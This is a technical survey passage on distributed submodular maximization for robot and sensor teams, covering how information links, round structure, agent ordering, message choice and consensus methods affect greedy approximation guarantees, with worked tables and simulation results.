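### Where to put a limited number of links

Suppose a designer has only m links but may place them anywhere. The guarantee depends mainly on b, the size of the largest set of agents with no links between them, so the aim is to keep b small. Pál Turán's 1941 theorem gives the layout that achieves a given b with the fewest links. It divides the agents into b groups of nearly equal size, with every pair linked inside each group and no links between groups.

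Grimsman and colleagues prove that this arrangement has the best possible guarantee for every m except one. The exception occurs when the designer is one link short of the complete graph, where the best plan is to leave out the link between the last two agents. Their proof uses only the bound 1/b, so the problem with 1/a doesn't affect it. The results for ten agents are as follows.

| Links available | Best arrangement | Guarantee |
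|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | Five pairs | 1/6 |
| 8 to 11 | Groups of 3, 3, 2 and 2 | 1/5 |
| 12 to 19 | Groups of 4, 3 and 3 | 1/4 |
| 20 to 43 | Two groups of 5 | 1/3 |
| 44 | Full sight, except between the last two agents | 1/2 |
| 45 | Full sight | 1/2 |

The guarantee rises in steps as a team adds links. A team with 20 links can add 23 more without improving the guarantee, but the next link raises it from one third to one half. Grimsman and colleagues call these flat stretches "dead zones". The extra links can still help in ordinary instances.

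Links between groups may not improve the guarantee either. Gharesifard and Smith consider cliques in which every member also sees the last agent of the previous clique. Their bound rises with the value of the linking agents' optimal strategies. But if every clique has at least two agents, the first agents of the cliques still can't see one another, so the guarantee is 1/(k + 1) with or without these links.

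The theorem treats all links as equally hard to provide and all agents as interchangeable. In a real team, a link between distant robots may need several relays. It also matters which agents are grouped together, because sharing choices helps more between two cameras that watch the same doorway than between two in different buildings.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Gharesifard and Smith also tested whether their quick-to-compute colouring bound predicts ordinary performance. In their simulation, 50 agents each picked one of three discs of radius 0.07, placed at random in a unit square, and f was the area covered by the chosen discs. They ran the local greedy rule on 100 random information graphs, ranging from almost no links to almost all possible links. The rank correlation between the bound and the covered area was 0.92, so agents generally covered more area on graphs with a higher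 bound.

However, both quantities tend to rise with the number of links, so the test doesn't show whether the bound predicts performance better than counting links would.

The bound is also a poor guide to the value the team reaches. Fifty discs without overlap would cover 77 per cent of the square, and fifty discs placed at random would cover roughly a little over half of it, by my estimate. Agents that see no other agent's choice would therefore reach at least about 70 per cent of OPT, although their guarantee is only 2 per cent.

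These bounds do not account for the actual objective, so they can be much lower than necessary. Suppose 100 cameras stand in a row and each sees the choices of the two before it. Taking every third camera, starting with the first, gives a set of 34 in which none sees another's choice, so the guarantee is 1/35, or about 3 per cent. But if views overlap only between cameras at most two places apart, each camera sees every earlier choice that affects its gain. The gain it calculates is therefore its real gain, and the team is guaranteed one half. Grimsman and colleagues mention an earlier result of this kind for task assignment, in which agents that can reach only nearby tasks need only local information to achieve one half.

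The graph bounds therefore suit a designer who must choose a network before knowing the task, or who expects an adversary to choose the task. For a known type of task, a bound that accounts for the overlap between agents can be much closer to what the team achieves. Corah and Michael published such bounds from 2017 onwards, and other researchers added more between 2022 and 2026.

Curvature is a simple way to bring in some information about the objective. Biggs, McMahon and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Submodular Maximization via the Greedy Algorithm and the Effects of Limited Information*, add it to the lower bound of Grimsman and colleagues. For a submodular objective with curvature c, their guarantee becomes

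1/(1 + c · a).

For two separate groups, a = 2, so the guarantee is 1/3 when c = 1, 1/2 when c = 0.5, and 1 when strategies don't overlap.

### When returns don't always diminish

The main aim of Biggs and colleagues was to cover objectives that aren't submodular. They measure the violation by the inverse curvature β, the smallest number such that a strategy's gain is always at least 1 − β times its gain after the team has added more strategies. It is zero exactly when the objective is submodular. If each agent finds its best strategy, the guarantee is

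(1 − β)² / [(1 − β)² + (c + β − cβ) · a].

Biggs and colleagues' example is a team of underwater vehicles searching for objects on a seabed divided into cells. The objective is the expected reduction in risk, where risk is the penalty for wrongly estimating how many objects a cell contains. The sensors miss some objects and raise false alarms, and their reliability depends on the type of seabed. Biggs and colleagues took the probabilities of the seabed types from an autonomous vehicle's survey of Boston Harbor, and chose the sensor's error rates themselves.

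In some cells, a third pass reduces risk by more than the second. A likely reason is that two conflicting readings leave the estimate unchanged, while a third can break the tie. With up to four passes per cell, β reaches 0.66. If each vehicle's planner achieves at least 80 per cent of the best available gain, the guarantee when each vehicle sees all earlier choices is about 22 per cent.

Putting the same numbers into their formula for limited sight gives 4.5 per cent for two separate groups. The formula is loose, since it gives only 8.6 per cent for a single group with full sight, where their other theorem proves 22 per cent. Biggs and colleagues expect that a tighter version exists.

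### Whether another rule could do better

All these bounds assume the local greedy rule, and Grimsman and colleagues left open whether a different rule could do better on the same graph. Most answers so far concern agents that use credit rules like those in covering games and revise their choices until they reach an equilibrium.

In *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games*, Seaton and Brown (2021) consider such games when k agents cannot see some of the others and act as if those agents were absent. The guarantee for equilibria then falls from 1/2 to 1/(k + 1). They argue that this worst case is fragile, as the instance with private and common targets shows. If the common target is worth 1.01 and the private ones 1, all the blind agents choose the common target, but if it is worth 0.99, they all take their private targets and lose almost nothing. Seaton and Brown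 suggest that a learning algorithm might exploit this fragility.

*Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (Singh, Wesley and Brown, 2025) extended the linear program for credit rules to any information network. Its numerical results suggested that no credit rule beats marginal-gain credit in covering problems with blind agents. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) proved this and also showed that if even one agent can't see one other, no credit rule for covering guarantees more than 50 per cent. Gairing's rule guarantees 63 per cent when every agent can see all the others.

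An example with two agents and two targets of equal value shows why. Agent 2 can take only target A. Agent 1 can take A or B, but can't see agent 2. Agent 1's credit depends only on a target's value and how many agents it sees there, so under any such rule it gets the same credit for A as for B. It may therefore choose A, and the team then covers one target instead of two.

When k agents see nobody, the same idea shows that no credit rule can guarantee more than 1/(k + 1), or 1/n if no agent sees any other. Marginal-gain credit reaches this limit if other agents can see at least one of the k agents. If they can see none of the k agents, and there are at least two other agents, it guarantees only 1/(k + 2). Singh and Brown also show that marginal-gain credit keeps its guarantee of one half if at least one agent in every pair sees the other.

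The results change when a second agent on a target adds some value. Singh and Brown computed guarantees for targets whose value grows as j^d when j agents choose them, where d = 0 is covering and d = 1 means no overlap. At d = 0.75, the best credit rule for full sight beats marginal-gain credit and stays close to the best possible when some agents are blind. In their example, the guarantee remains above one half even if all agents are blind. This can only hold for small teams, because n blind agents might all choose one target and collect n^0.75 instead of n, which is at most half of OPT once n reaches 16.

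These results cover only equilibria, and *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy* (2026) reports that a problem may have no fixed equilibrium when sight is restricted. Agents that choose once in order always finish, but agents that revise their choices may keep doing so indefinitely if their links form a cycle. In the paper's experiments on randomly generated problems, however, agents that repeatedly played best responses did unexpectedly well despite restricted sight, and they tended to reach a better equilibrium than one picked at random from all equilibria.

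### Choosing links for a known problem

If the designer knows the targets and each agent's options, a few well-chosen links can be enough. *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games* (Collins, Hill and Brown, 2026) studies covering problems in which each agent picks one target. It assumes that no agent has two options of equal value and that the agents can all choose different targets.

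Their algorithm starts from an equilibrium of the game with full sight in which no two agents share a target. Agent i needs to see agent j only if i could take j's target and that target is worth more than i's own. With exactly these links, the starting equilibrium is the only one, and if any link is removed, it is no longer an equilibrium. In the example with four agents and five targets, three links chosen this way give the team a total of 9, the best possible, whereas the three links of the restricted pattern gave 6.

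The method took milliseconds on a desktop computer for 1,000 agents with 11 options each. But whoever runs it has already computed a good joint choice and could send each agent its target. Collins and colleagues see it as useful for planning, such as deciding which radio links to reinforce before a disaster.

They also show that adding a link can make the outcome worse. In one example, four agents cover targets worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, for a total of 3. Agent 4 avoids the 0.7 target because it sees agent 3 there. If agent 2 can also see agent 3, a second equilibrium appears in which agents 2 and 3 have swapped targets. Agent 4 can't see agent 2, so it joins agent 2 on the 0.7 target and leaves the 0.6 target uncovered. The total falls to 2.4, or 80 per cent of the optimum.

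## 2018 to 2022: fewer rounds, better orders and better messages

Sequential greedy is slow in a large team because n agents need n turns, and their choices may have to cross many links to reach the next agent. From 2018, researchers looked for ways to let several agents choose at once, order the agents so that messages cross fewer links, and make each message more useful.

### Several agents in each step

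*Distributed Submodular Maximization with Parallel Execution* (Sun, Grimsman and Marden, 2020) examines how much a team loses if its n agents must finish in q steps. All agents in a step choose at the same time, and each knows every choice from the earlier steps. Let r be n/q, rounded up. At least one step has r or more agents, who can't see one another's choices, so the bound of Grimsman and colleagues limits the guarantee to at most 1/r.

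Sun and colleagues prove that the best guarantee is 1/(r + 1), which a team reaches by dividing its agents evenly between the steps. The guarantee rises to 1/r if n is one more than a multiple of q and the extra agent goes in the last step. For example, with five agents and two steps, putting two agents in the first step and three in the second guarantees one third of OPT, while the reverse order guarantees only a quarter.

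In an example with five agents and seven targets, the best total is 13. Sequential greedy reaches 11 in five steps. The total falls to 9 with three steps and 8 with two, although the guarantee in both cases is one third of the best total.

With five steps, the guarantee is 1/11, or 9 per cent, for 50 agents and 1 per cent for 500. The number of steps must therefore grow in proportion to the number of agents to keep the guarantee fixed for every objective.

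Most of the communication in such a scheme does not improve the guarantee. If the 50 agents see every choice from earlier steps, the information graph has 1,000 links. The same guarantee holds with 100 links if the agents form ten separate groups of five, where one member of each group chooses in each step and sees only its own group's earlier choices.

Curvature helps more here than in the bound of Biggs and colleagues. With curvature c, Sun and colleagues guarantee

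(r − (r − 1)c) / (r + c).

For ten groups and c = 0.5, this guarantee is 52 per cent, compared with 17 per cent from the formula 1/(1 + c · a). The improvement comes from applying curvature a second time. When c is below 1, the groups can't completely duplicate one another's choices, so the team's value grows with the number of groups. As r increases, the guarantee falls towards 1 − c instead of zero, and at c = 1 it is 1/(r + 1) again.

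### Random rounds and pairwise redundancy

The worst cases need many agents that could all take the same target. In sensing, a robot's view overlaps mainly with the views of robots nearby. Corah and Michael (2018), in *Distributed submodular maximization on partition matroids for planning on large sensor networks*, used this to plan in a fixed number of rounds. They measure the possible overlap between agents i and j by the pairwise redundancy

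wᵢⱼ = max [f({xᵢ}) + f({xⱼ}) − f({xᵢ, xⱼ})],

where the maximum runs over the strategies of both agents. For cameras, this is the largest area that both could cover at once. It is zero for cameras too far apart to view the same ground.

As in Corah and Michael's 2017 method, agents in the same round ignore one another's choices, but each agent now draws its round number at random from 1 to k, without consulting the others.

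Suppose that ignoring several agents inflates an agent's expected gain by no more than the sum of its pairwise redundancies with them. These redundancies then take the place of the excess E in the 2017 bound, so that

OPT ≤ 2 f(A) + Σ wᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over the pairs that share a round. Any given pair shares a round with probability 1/k. If W is the total redundancy of all pairs, the average value of f(A) over the random draws is therefore at least (OPT − W/k)/2.

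Assigning agents to rounds at random leaves only 1/k of the redundancy within rounds on average. A better grouping could leave less, but finding the best one is NP-hard.

### Which objectives allow the bound

Adding up pairwise redundancies is valid only if other agents' choices never increase the redundancy between two strategies. Formally, for all sets A ⊆ B and strategies x and y outside B,

f(A ∪ {x}) + f(A ∪ {y}) − f(A) − f(A ∪ {x, y}) ≥ f(B ∪ {x}) + f(B ∪ {y}) − f(B) − f(B ∪ {x, y}).

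Each side measures how much y reduces the marginal gain of x. Corah and Michael call this condition supermodularity of conditioning, but later papers often call it second-order submodularity.

Coverage satisfies the condition because the left side is the area that x and y both see and nothing in A sees, which cannot increase as A grows. Corah and Michael prove that coverage still satisfies the condition when each sensor may independently fail to detect what it views.

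Mutual information can violate it. Suppose two boxes are each blue or green with equal probability. One sensor reads the colour of the first box, another reads the second, and a third detects only whether the colours match. Each reading gives one bit of information and any two give two bits, so all the pairwise redundancies are zero. But all three give only two bits, so the last reading adds nothing. Corah and Michael make the same point with a longer row of boxes, and note that it invalidates a corollary in their 2017 paper on exploration.

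Some information objectives do meet the condition. *Sensor Planning for Large Numbers of Robots* (Corah, 2020) proves this for mutual information when the sensors have no noise and the map cells are independent.

### Why the number of rounds need not grow

Suppose there are n robots, each robot's view can overlap with those of at most four others, by up to 10 square metres each, and the best joint choice covers at least 100 square metres per robot. Counting each pair once, W is at most 20n, while OPT is at least 100n. With four rounds, W/k is at most 5n, which is at most 5 per cent of OPT. The average value is then at least (1 − 0.05)/2 of OPT, or 47.5 per cent, for any number of robots.

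| Robots | Turns under sequential greedy | Guarantee with four equal steps, any objective | Average guarantee with four random rounds, overlap as above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 25% | 47.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.8% | 47.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.4% | 47.5% |

In general, if W is at most α · OPT, then α/ε rounds (rounded up) guarantee at least (1 − ε)/2 of OPT on average. Corah and Michael show that α stays bounded on average if the density of agents is limited, redundancy falls quickly enough with distance, and OPT grows in proportion to the team's size. Adding agents to the same small area breaks these assumptions, and W then grows roughly with the square of the team's size while OPT levels off.

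Corah and Michael tested the method with 50 agents placed at random in a unit square. Each agent picked one of ten nearby discs, and f was the area the chosen discs covered. They tuned the disc sizes so that ignoring teammates would reduce this area as much as possible. The shortfall compared with sequential greedy roughly halved whenever the number of rounds doubled. With eight rounds, it was about a tenth of the shortfall when all agents chose at once.

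The bound explains little of this success. The value of f can't exceed 1, but W was mostly between 13 and 17, so with eight rounds W/k alone is larger than OPT and the bound guarantees nothing. W is this large partly because wᵢⱼ assumes both agents take the strategies that overlap most, which they have good reason to avoid.

In a second test, the agents tried to detect 50 events with sensors that became less reliable with distance. The team now used W to set the number of rounds, to keep the average redundancy inside rounds below 0.4. This took four to ten rounds, and the results were only slightly worse than with sequential greedy. A local version, in which each agent uses only its own redundancies to decide how many rounds to draw from, did equally well. But agents in crowded places sometimes drew from as many as 33 rounds, which could mean a long wait. Ignoring agents beyond a fixed distance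 made little difference in either version.

Corah later simulated target tracking with up to 96 robots. Two to four rounds of planning often left about as much uncertainty about the targets' positions as sequential planning did. Coordination helped less in exploration, where it sped up early mapping but did not consistently shorten the whole task.

### An order that suits the network

Random rounds save planning time, but the order of the agents may matter more if radio communication takes longer than planning. *Execution Order Matters in Greedy Algorithms with Limited Information* (Konda, Grimsman and Marden, 2021) assumes that planning takes no time and that sending a message over one link takes one time step. Each agent sends all the choices made so far along the shortest route to the next agent in the order.

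Six agents on a line need five steps if they choose in order along it, but can need 17 if the order jumps back and forth. For n agents on a line, a bad order can take ⌊n²/2⌋ − 1 steps, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Konda and colleagues prove that no order takes longer than this on any connected network whose links work in both directions. The best order on such a network takes at most 2n − 4 steps (for n ≥ 3), and it takes longest when the network is a star.

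Finding the best order is impractical in a large network, and the agents may not know the whole network. Konda and colleagues therefore use depth-first search to let the agents find a good order as they go. A single message travels through the network and collects the agents' choices.

1. When an agent first receives the message, it picks the strategy with the largest marginal gain given the choices listed there and adds its own.
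2. It then sends the message to a neighbour that has not chosen yet.
3. If it has no such neighbour, it returns the message to the agent it first came from, which then looks for another neighbour that has not chosen.
4. The search ends when the message is back at the starting agent and none of that agent's neighbours still has to choose.

The message moves forward n − 1 times, once to each new agent, and back at most n − 1 times, so the total is at most 2n − 2 steps. If the agents know n, they can stop once the last agent has chosen, without sending the message back. Every agent receives all the earlier choices, so the guarantee is still one half.

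One-way links make the problem much harder. Suppose three agents form a one-way chain, and five others can send only to its start and receive only from its end. Every message from one of the five to another takes four steps, so even the best order needs 16 steps. Depth-first search doesn't work here because an agent can't return a message over a one-way link.

| Most steps for 100 agents | Two-way links | One-way links allowed |
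|---|---|---|
| Best order | 196 | 2,500 |
| Depth-first search | 198 | – |
| Worst order | 4,999 | 9,801 |

The number of steps under the best order can therefore grow with n² when links are one-way. Messages also grow with the team, so Xu and colleagues arrive at cubic growth for sequential greedy.

Konda and colleagues compared the orders on 200 random two-way networks of six agents. Depth-first search took nearly as few steps as the best order and never more than 12. On 300 networks of 40 agents, it never took more than 80 steps, while random orders took far longer and varied more.

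The choice between depth-first search and random rounds depends on how long planning takes compared with sending a message. On a line of 100 agents, a depth-first search from one end takes 99 steps of communication and 100 turns of planning. Four random rounds take only four turns of planning, but the choices may have to cross the whole line after each of the first three, which takes up to 297 steps. In that worst case, the rounds are faster if a turn of planning takes more than about twice as long as sending a message over one link. Their advantage is greater if agents need to hear only from others nearby.

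### Choosing which choice to send

Some teams can't share every choice, however well they order the agents. *Strategic Information Sharing in Greedy Submodular Maximization* (Grimsman, Hespanha and Marden, 2018) considers a team divided into m groups. Each agent sees the earlier choices in its own group, and each group can send only one member's choice to all later groups.

Without messages between groups, the guarantee is 1/(m + 1), and fixing each group's sender in advance doesn't improve it if every group has at least two agents. Suppose one member of a group takes a target worth 10 and another takes a target worth 1. If later groups are told only about the second target, their agents may all take the one worth 10 again.

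Grimsman and colleagues instead have each group send the choice that had the largest marginal gain when it was made. In an example with seven agents in three groups, the best possible total is 19. The agents reach 13 when the senders are fixed in advance and 16 with this rule.

The improvement in the guarantee has a short proof. Let w be the size of the largest group, and let gₖ be the sum of the gains that the agents in group k expect. The choice the group sends accounts for at least gₖ/w of this sum, so it raises the combined value of the messages by at least gₖ/w. The messages are all choices the team has made, so their combined value is at most f(A). Therefore Σ gₖ ≤ w · f(A), and

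OPT ≤ f(A) + Σ gₖ ≤ (1 + w) f(A).

The guarantee is therefore at least 1/(1 + w), however many groups there are. For m groups of equal size w, the exact value is

1 / (1 + Σ (1 − 1/w)ʲ),

with j running from 0 to m − 1. Grimsman and colleagues also prove that no other rule for picking strategies or messages can guarantee more under the same limit.

| 100 agents | Sender fixed in advance | Choice with the largest gain |
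|---|---|---|
| 2 groups of 50 | 33.3% | 33.6% |
| 4 groups of 25 | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| 10 groups of 10 | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| 20 groups of 5 | 4.8% | 16.8% |
| 50 pairs | 2.0% | 33.3% |

Both rules send the same number of messages, so the difference within each row comes entirely from what the messages contain. The rows are harder to compare with one another because the last of 50 pairs receives 49 choices from other groups, while the second of two groups of 50 receives only one.

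The published formula also covers groups of unequal size, but it can be too high when a small group comes first. For one pair followed by many groups of ten, it gives about 1/7. But if all of the pair's strategies are worthless, its message is useless, and applying the formula to the remaining groups gives about 1/11. The bound 1/(1 + w) is still correct in this case.

### Passing on an option

A message can also give a later agent a new option. In *The Impact of Message Passing in Agent-Based Submodular Maximization* (2020), Grimsman, Kirchner and colleagues let each agent pass on the best option it could not take itself, and a later agent may take this instead of one of its own. This makes sense only for some tasks. A drone with spare bandwidth can transmit another drone's measurement, but it usually can't fly a trajectory that starts somewhere else.

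Every agent here sees all the earlier choices, so the team is guaranteed at least half of the best value it could reach without passing options between agents. If each of the n agents makes one choice and passes one option along, the guarantee rises to n/(2n − 1) of that value, which is 67 per cent for two agents and 53 per cent for ten. Passing more options along doesn't improve the guarantee.

Typical gains were more encouraging. Grimsman and colleagues simulated three aircraft that each took ten images of ground targets and could send two measurements to a central station. In a million random instances, passing on two options improved the joint choice about two thirds of the time and made it worse about 1 per cent of the time. The value was always between 90 and 200 per cent of what ordinary sequential greedy achieved.

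## 2019 to 2023: reaching 63 per cent by exchanging probabilities

Sequential greedy's guarantee stays close to one half even with a better order of agents and better messages. Continuous greedy guarantees 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, but each step depends on the whole team's probabilities, which a single agent does not know.

An agent can instead keep its own copy of everyone's probabilities and correct it by exchanging copies with its neighbours. Algorithms that bring such copies into agreement are called consensus methods. The copies always lag behind the true probabilities, so the guarantee is 63 per cent minus an error. This is useful for a real team only if the error is small enough.

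### Averaging the copies

Robey, Adibi and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Algorithms for Submodular Maximization with Distributed Constraints*, introduced Constraint-Distributed Continuous Greedy (CDCG). To their knowledge, it was the first algorithm to guarantee a 1 − 1/e approximation when each agent has its own strategy set and talks only to its neighbours. Earlier consensus methods addressed problems in which each agent has its own objective and the team maximises the average.

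In CDCG, each agent i keeps a list yᵢ with one number for every strategy in X, including the other agents' strategies. All the numbers start at zero. In each of T rounds, all agents do the following at the same time.

1. It computes the derivative of F at yᵢ for each of its own strategies and picks the strategy with the largest one.
2. It replaces its list with a weighted average of its own list and its neighbours' lists.
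3. It adds n/T to the entry of the strategy it picked.

As a formula, the update is

yᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ + (n/T) vᵢ,

where vᵢ is 1 for the picked strategy and 0 for all others. The weights wᵢⱼ form the mixing matrix W. They are non-negative and symmetric, they are zero for agents without a direct link, and every row and column sums to 1.

Averaging with such weights leaves the mean of all n lists unchanged. The mean therefore grows only in step 3, where the value for each agent's picked strategy rises by 1/T, as in continuous greedy. The agent has to add n/T because averaging spreads the addition over n lists. With three agents and T = 100, an agent adds 0.03 to its own list, and repeated averaging leaves about 0.01 of it in each.

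In the earlier two-camera example, camera 1 chooses between areas of 101 and 100 square metres, and camera 2 can view only part of the larger one. Suppose the cameras average their lists with equal weights and T = 100. In the first two rounds, camera 1 adds probability to the larger area because its list does not yet include camera 2's probability. In round 3 the two areas look equally good to camera 1, and from round 4 on it chooses the smaller one. The mean list ends with a value of about 198 out of 200, compared with 199 for central continuous greedy.

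At the end, each agent must turn its probabilities into one strategy. Robey and colleagues leave this step to existing rounding methods, but an agent's list doesn't quite suit them because the agent's own probabilities sum to more than 1. This happens because its latest additions are still in its own list at n times their proper size. With ten agents, all directly linked, and T = 100, the sum is 1.09. On a ring where each agent gives a weight of one third to itself and to each neighbour, the sum is about 1.5 for T = 50.

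### How the error grows

Robey and colleagues prove that every agent's final list satisfies

F(yᵢ) ≥ (1 − 1/e) OPT − LD²/(2T) − [LD²(n² + n^(5/2)) + n^(5/2) DG] / [T(1 − β)].

G bounds the size of F's gradient, and L bounds how fast the gradient changes, so L is at least the largest overlap between two strategies. D is the greatest distance between two valid lists of probabilities. The number β, which describes the network, is the second-largest eigenvalue of W in absolute value. Each round of averaging reduces the differences between the lists to at most β times their previous size.

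The proof follows the mean list. Every round adds new differences between the lists, of a size proportional to n/T, while averaging shrinks the old ones. The differences therefore never exceed a multiple of 1/(T(1 − β)). Each agent computes its derivatives at a point this close to the mean, so its pick is nearly as good as the pick of a central computer. Summing the small losses over T rounds gives the error. (The last step of the proof yields n^(3/2) DG where the theorem has n^(5/2) DG. The theorem still holds, since its error is the larger one.)

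Robey and colleagues summarise the result as an error of ε after O(1/ε) rounds. This is correct for a fixed team on a fixed network, but it leaves out how the error depends on the team and the network. If every agent has at least two strategies, D² is 2n, so the main term is about 2L · n^(7/2) / (T(1 − β)). Doubling the team multiplies this term by about 11, even if β stays the same.

β is 0 when all agents are directly linked with equal weights, but on sparse networks it changes with the number of agents. On the ring with weights of one third, 1/(1 − β) rises from about 8 for ten agents to about 760 for a hundred, because information has further to travel.

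Part of the growth comes from the proof, which bounds the length of each agent's vᵢ by D, although that length is exactly 1. Using the true length lowers the main term to about 2L · n² / (T(1 − β)). The table gives the number of rounds after which the terms containing L add up to no more than L.

| Team and network | Rounds by the published theorem | Rounds with the tighter step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, all linked | 8,300 | 200 |
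| 10 agents, ring | 65,000 | 1,600 |
| 100 agents, all linked | 22 million | 20,000 |
| 100 agents, ring | 17 billion | 15 million |

A larger team usually has a larger OPT and can tolerate a larger absolute error. If OPT grows in proportion to n, the figures in the rows for 100 agents shrink by a factor of ten, but the ring is still too slow for robots that replan every few seconds.

### The coverage test

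Robey and colleagues tested CDCG on a 10-by-10 grid of points with up to ten agents. Each agent could stay still or move one step in any of four directions, and it saw a square of points around it. The objective was the number of points that at least one agent saw. They ran CDCG for 100 rounds from each of ten random starting layouts. Its solutions were optimal or nearly optimal for every team size, while sequential greedy began to fall behind with more than eight agents. When all agents started at the centre of the grid, sequential greedy stopped at a local maximum, while CDCG found the optimum.

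In this test, all agents had direct links to one another and every weight was 1/n, so one round of averaging gave every agent the exact mean of the previous lists. The results therefore support gradual commitment over choosing in turn, but they don't show how CDCG performs on a sparse network.

The theorem doesn't explain the good results either. With n = 10 and T = 100, the terms containing L add up to 83L, and L is at least 1 if any two strategies share a grid point. Since 63 per cent of OPT is at most 63 points here, the guaranteed value is below zero.

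CDCG also assumes that each agent can compute F and its gradient exactly. This is easy for coverage, because a point's contribution to F is 1 minus the product of (1 − y) over all strategies that cover it. For a general objective, it is impractical even for small teams. Ten agents with five strategies each have 50 strategies in total, so computing F exactly would take about 10¹⁵ evaluations of f.

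### Taking the maximum instead

Rezazadeh and Kia's method removes the need for exact gradients and makes the final rounding simple. Each agent again keeps a list of all agents' probabilities, and each of the T rounds has three steps.

1. The agent draws K random sets from the probabilities in its list, and averages the marginal gain of each of its own strategies over these sets. This estimates the derivatives of F.
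2. It adds 1/T to the entry of the strategy with the largest estimate.
3. It exchanges lists with its neighbours and keeps the highest value it has for each strategy.

The third step, called maximum consensus, works because only agent i changes the probabilities of agent i's strategies, and it never lowers them. So the higher of two different values for the same strategy is always the more recent. A new value crosses one link per round, so no list is more than d rounds out of date, where d is the network's diameter.

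An agent's entries for its own strategies are always exact, and they sum to 1 after T rounds. The agent can then draw its final strategy from these probabilities without sending another message, and the expected value of the team's choice is at least F. In the two-camera example, each camera receives the other's latest probability immediately, so with exact derivatives the result matches that of central continuous greedy.

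*Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation* (2026) studies agents that learn their behaviour over time. It replaces F with the expected value when each agent draws exactly one strategy, so the agents optimise the distribution they act on.

### What the bound requires

For one strategy per agent, Rezazadeh and Kia prove that the expected value of the team's choice is at least

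(1 − e^(−c))/c · [1 − (2cnd + cn/2 + 1) · n/T] · OPT

with probability at least 1 − 2T|X| e^(−K/(8T²)), where the probability refers to the random sets. The term 2cnd accounts for out-of-date lists, cn/2 for steps of finite size and 1 for sampling errors. Curvature c multiplies the first two because old information about another agent matters only if the strategies overlap. A lower curvature therefore improves the ratio in front and also reduces the number of rounds.

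The error grows roughly with n²d/T. It is a fraction of OPT, so it can't be compared directly with CDCG's absolute error. It is also pessimistic for large teams, because the proof allows any two strategies to overlap by as much as c · OPT. If no strategy is worth much more than OPT/n, the same argument gives an error that grows with nd/T.

The number of samples, K, is the harder requirement. The proof requires every estimated derivative to be within OPT/(2T) of its true value. Halving a sampling error takes four times as many samples, so K has to grow with T². Rezazadeh and Kia write that the probability improves as T and K increase, but increasing T alone lowers it.

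They also describe a variant in which the agents repeat the exchange d times in every round. This keeps all lists up to date, so the term 2cnd disappears and the bound equals that of the central algorithm. They present the variant as a way to get a better guarantee through extra communication, but it can also reduce the communication needed for a fixed guarantee, because the team needs far fewer rounds. For example, a ring of ten agents might place 15 devices, with d = 5, c = 1 and 35 strategies in total. Here, 15 takes the place of n. According to the formulas, keeping the loss in brackets at 10 per cent with a probability of 95 per cent requires the following.

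| | Rounds | Exchanges with neighbours | Samples per agent and round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange per round | 23,775 | 23,775 | 78 billion |
| Five exchanges per round | 1,275 | 6,375 | 190 million |

### Fifteen locations on a ring

In Rezazadeh and Kia's own test, ten agents on a ring place 15 devices to collect data from 4,500 sources, each of which transmits to the nearest device. Five agents each place two devices and can choose from five of the 15 possible locations, while the other five each place one device and can choose from two. The objective is higher when sources are closer to devices, and the best joint choice fills every location.

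With 50 rounds and 1,000 samples, the agents filled 14.3 locations on average over 50 random layouts and reached 96 per cent of the optimal value. At these settings, the formulas for the guarantee and for its probability both give negative numbers, so the theorem provides no useful guarantee for this test.

Rezazadeh and Kia compared the consensus method with sequential greedy in six orders around the ring. Sequential greedy reached 78, 80, 82, 83, 92 and 99 per cent of the optimal value, depending on the order. It did badly when agents with many options went first and took locations that agents with few options needed. The consensus method doesn't depend on an order, and it beat sequential greedy in five of the six cases.

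The consensus method took about 40 seconds of computation per agent, against less than one second for sequential greedy. An agent with five possible locations estimated 250,000 marginal gains under the consensus method but needed only nine under sequential greedy. Running sequential greedy in all six orders and keeping the best result would have taken less than six seconds of computation per agent and reached at least 99 per cent on average, although the agents would have had to wait for one another. The test is therefore good evidence against relying on a single arbitrary order, but weaker evidence that continuous greedy is worth the extra computation.

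In a separate test where each agent placed one device, Rezazadeh and Kia ran both consensus methods with 50 rounds and 1,000 samples. Their method reached 93 per cent of the optimum and CDCG reached 91 per cent, in about the same time, and they found no significant difference in performance. But CDCG needed a central rounding step because some agents' own probabilities summed to more than 1. The excess shrank with more rounds.

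### Messages and networks

A CDCG message has an entry for every strategy of every agent. For 100 agents with ten strategies each, that is 1,000 numbers, or about 4 kilobytes at four bytes per number. The slowest radio mentioned earlier, at 0.25 megabits per second, needs 0.13 seconds to send it, so 1,000 rounds take more than two minutes. With a depth-first search, sequential greedy would finish in at most 198 messages, each listing at most 100 choices.

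In Rezazadeh and Kia's method, agents send only the nonzero probabilities. Each agent gives a positive probability to at most one new strategy per round, so the lists start short and grow. But descriptions of the strategies may take up more of the message than the probabilities do. An agent needs these descriptions to evaluate f on a random set, and each one can be a full trajectory or a set of image features.

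Xu and colleagues consider these requirements impractical for robots. They report that a distributed algorithm with the 1 − 1/e guarantee can take tens of minutes to make one joint decision for ten simulated robots, even without communication delays, because the number of iterations grows almost as the cube of the team's size.

Both consensus methods also assume a connected network with two-way links and agents that work in synchronised rounds. The proof for CDCG requires two-way links because the weights must be symmetric. Maximum consensus should tolerate one-way links as long as information from every agent can reach every other agent, but Rezazadeh and Kia prove their result only for two-way links and leave lost messages to future work.

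### Cheaper methods when the objective is known

Zhang and colleagues designed their algorithms for objectives that change from round to round, but point out that the algorithms also work for a fixed f that the team knows in advance. The agents run the algorithm for T rounds with the same f, then carry out the joint choice from one round picked at random. All agents have to use the same round, which they can agree on beforehand. The algorithms use the weighted gradient described earlier and run on any connected network.

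They compare the amount of computation by counting evaluations of f. In the table, N is the total number of strategies, and the counts omit constant factors.

| Method | Guaranteed value | Evaluations of f |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential greedy with full sight | OPT/(1 + c) | N |
| CDCG | (1 − 1/e) OPT − ε | N · 2^N / ε |
| Rezazadeh and Kia | (1 − e^(−c))/c · OPT − ε | N · log(1/ε) / ε³ |
| Zhang and colleagues | (1 − e^(−c))/c · OPT − ε | N / ε² |

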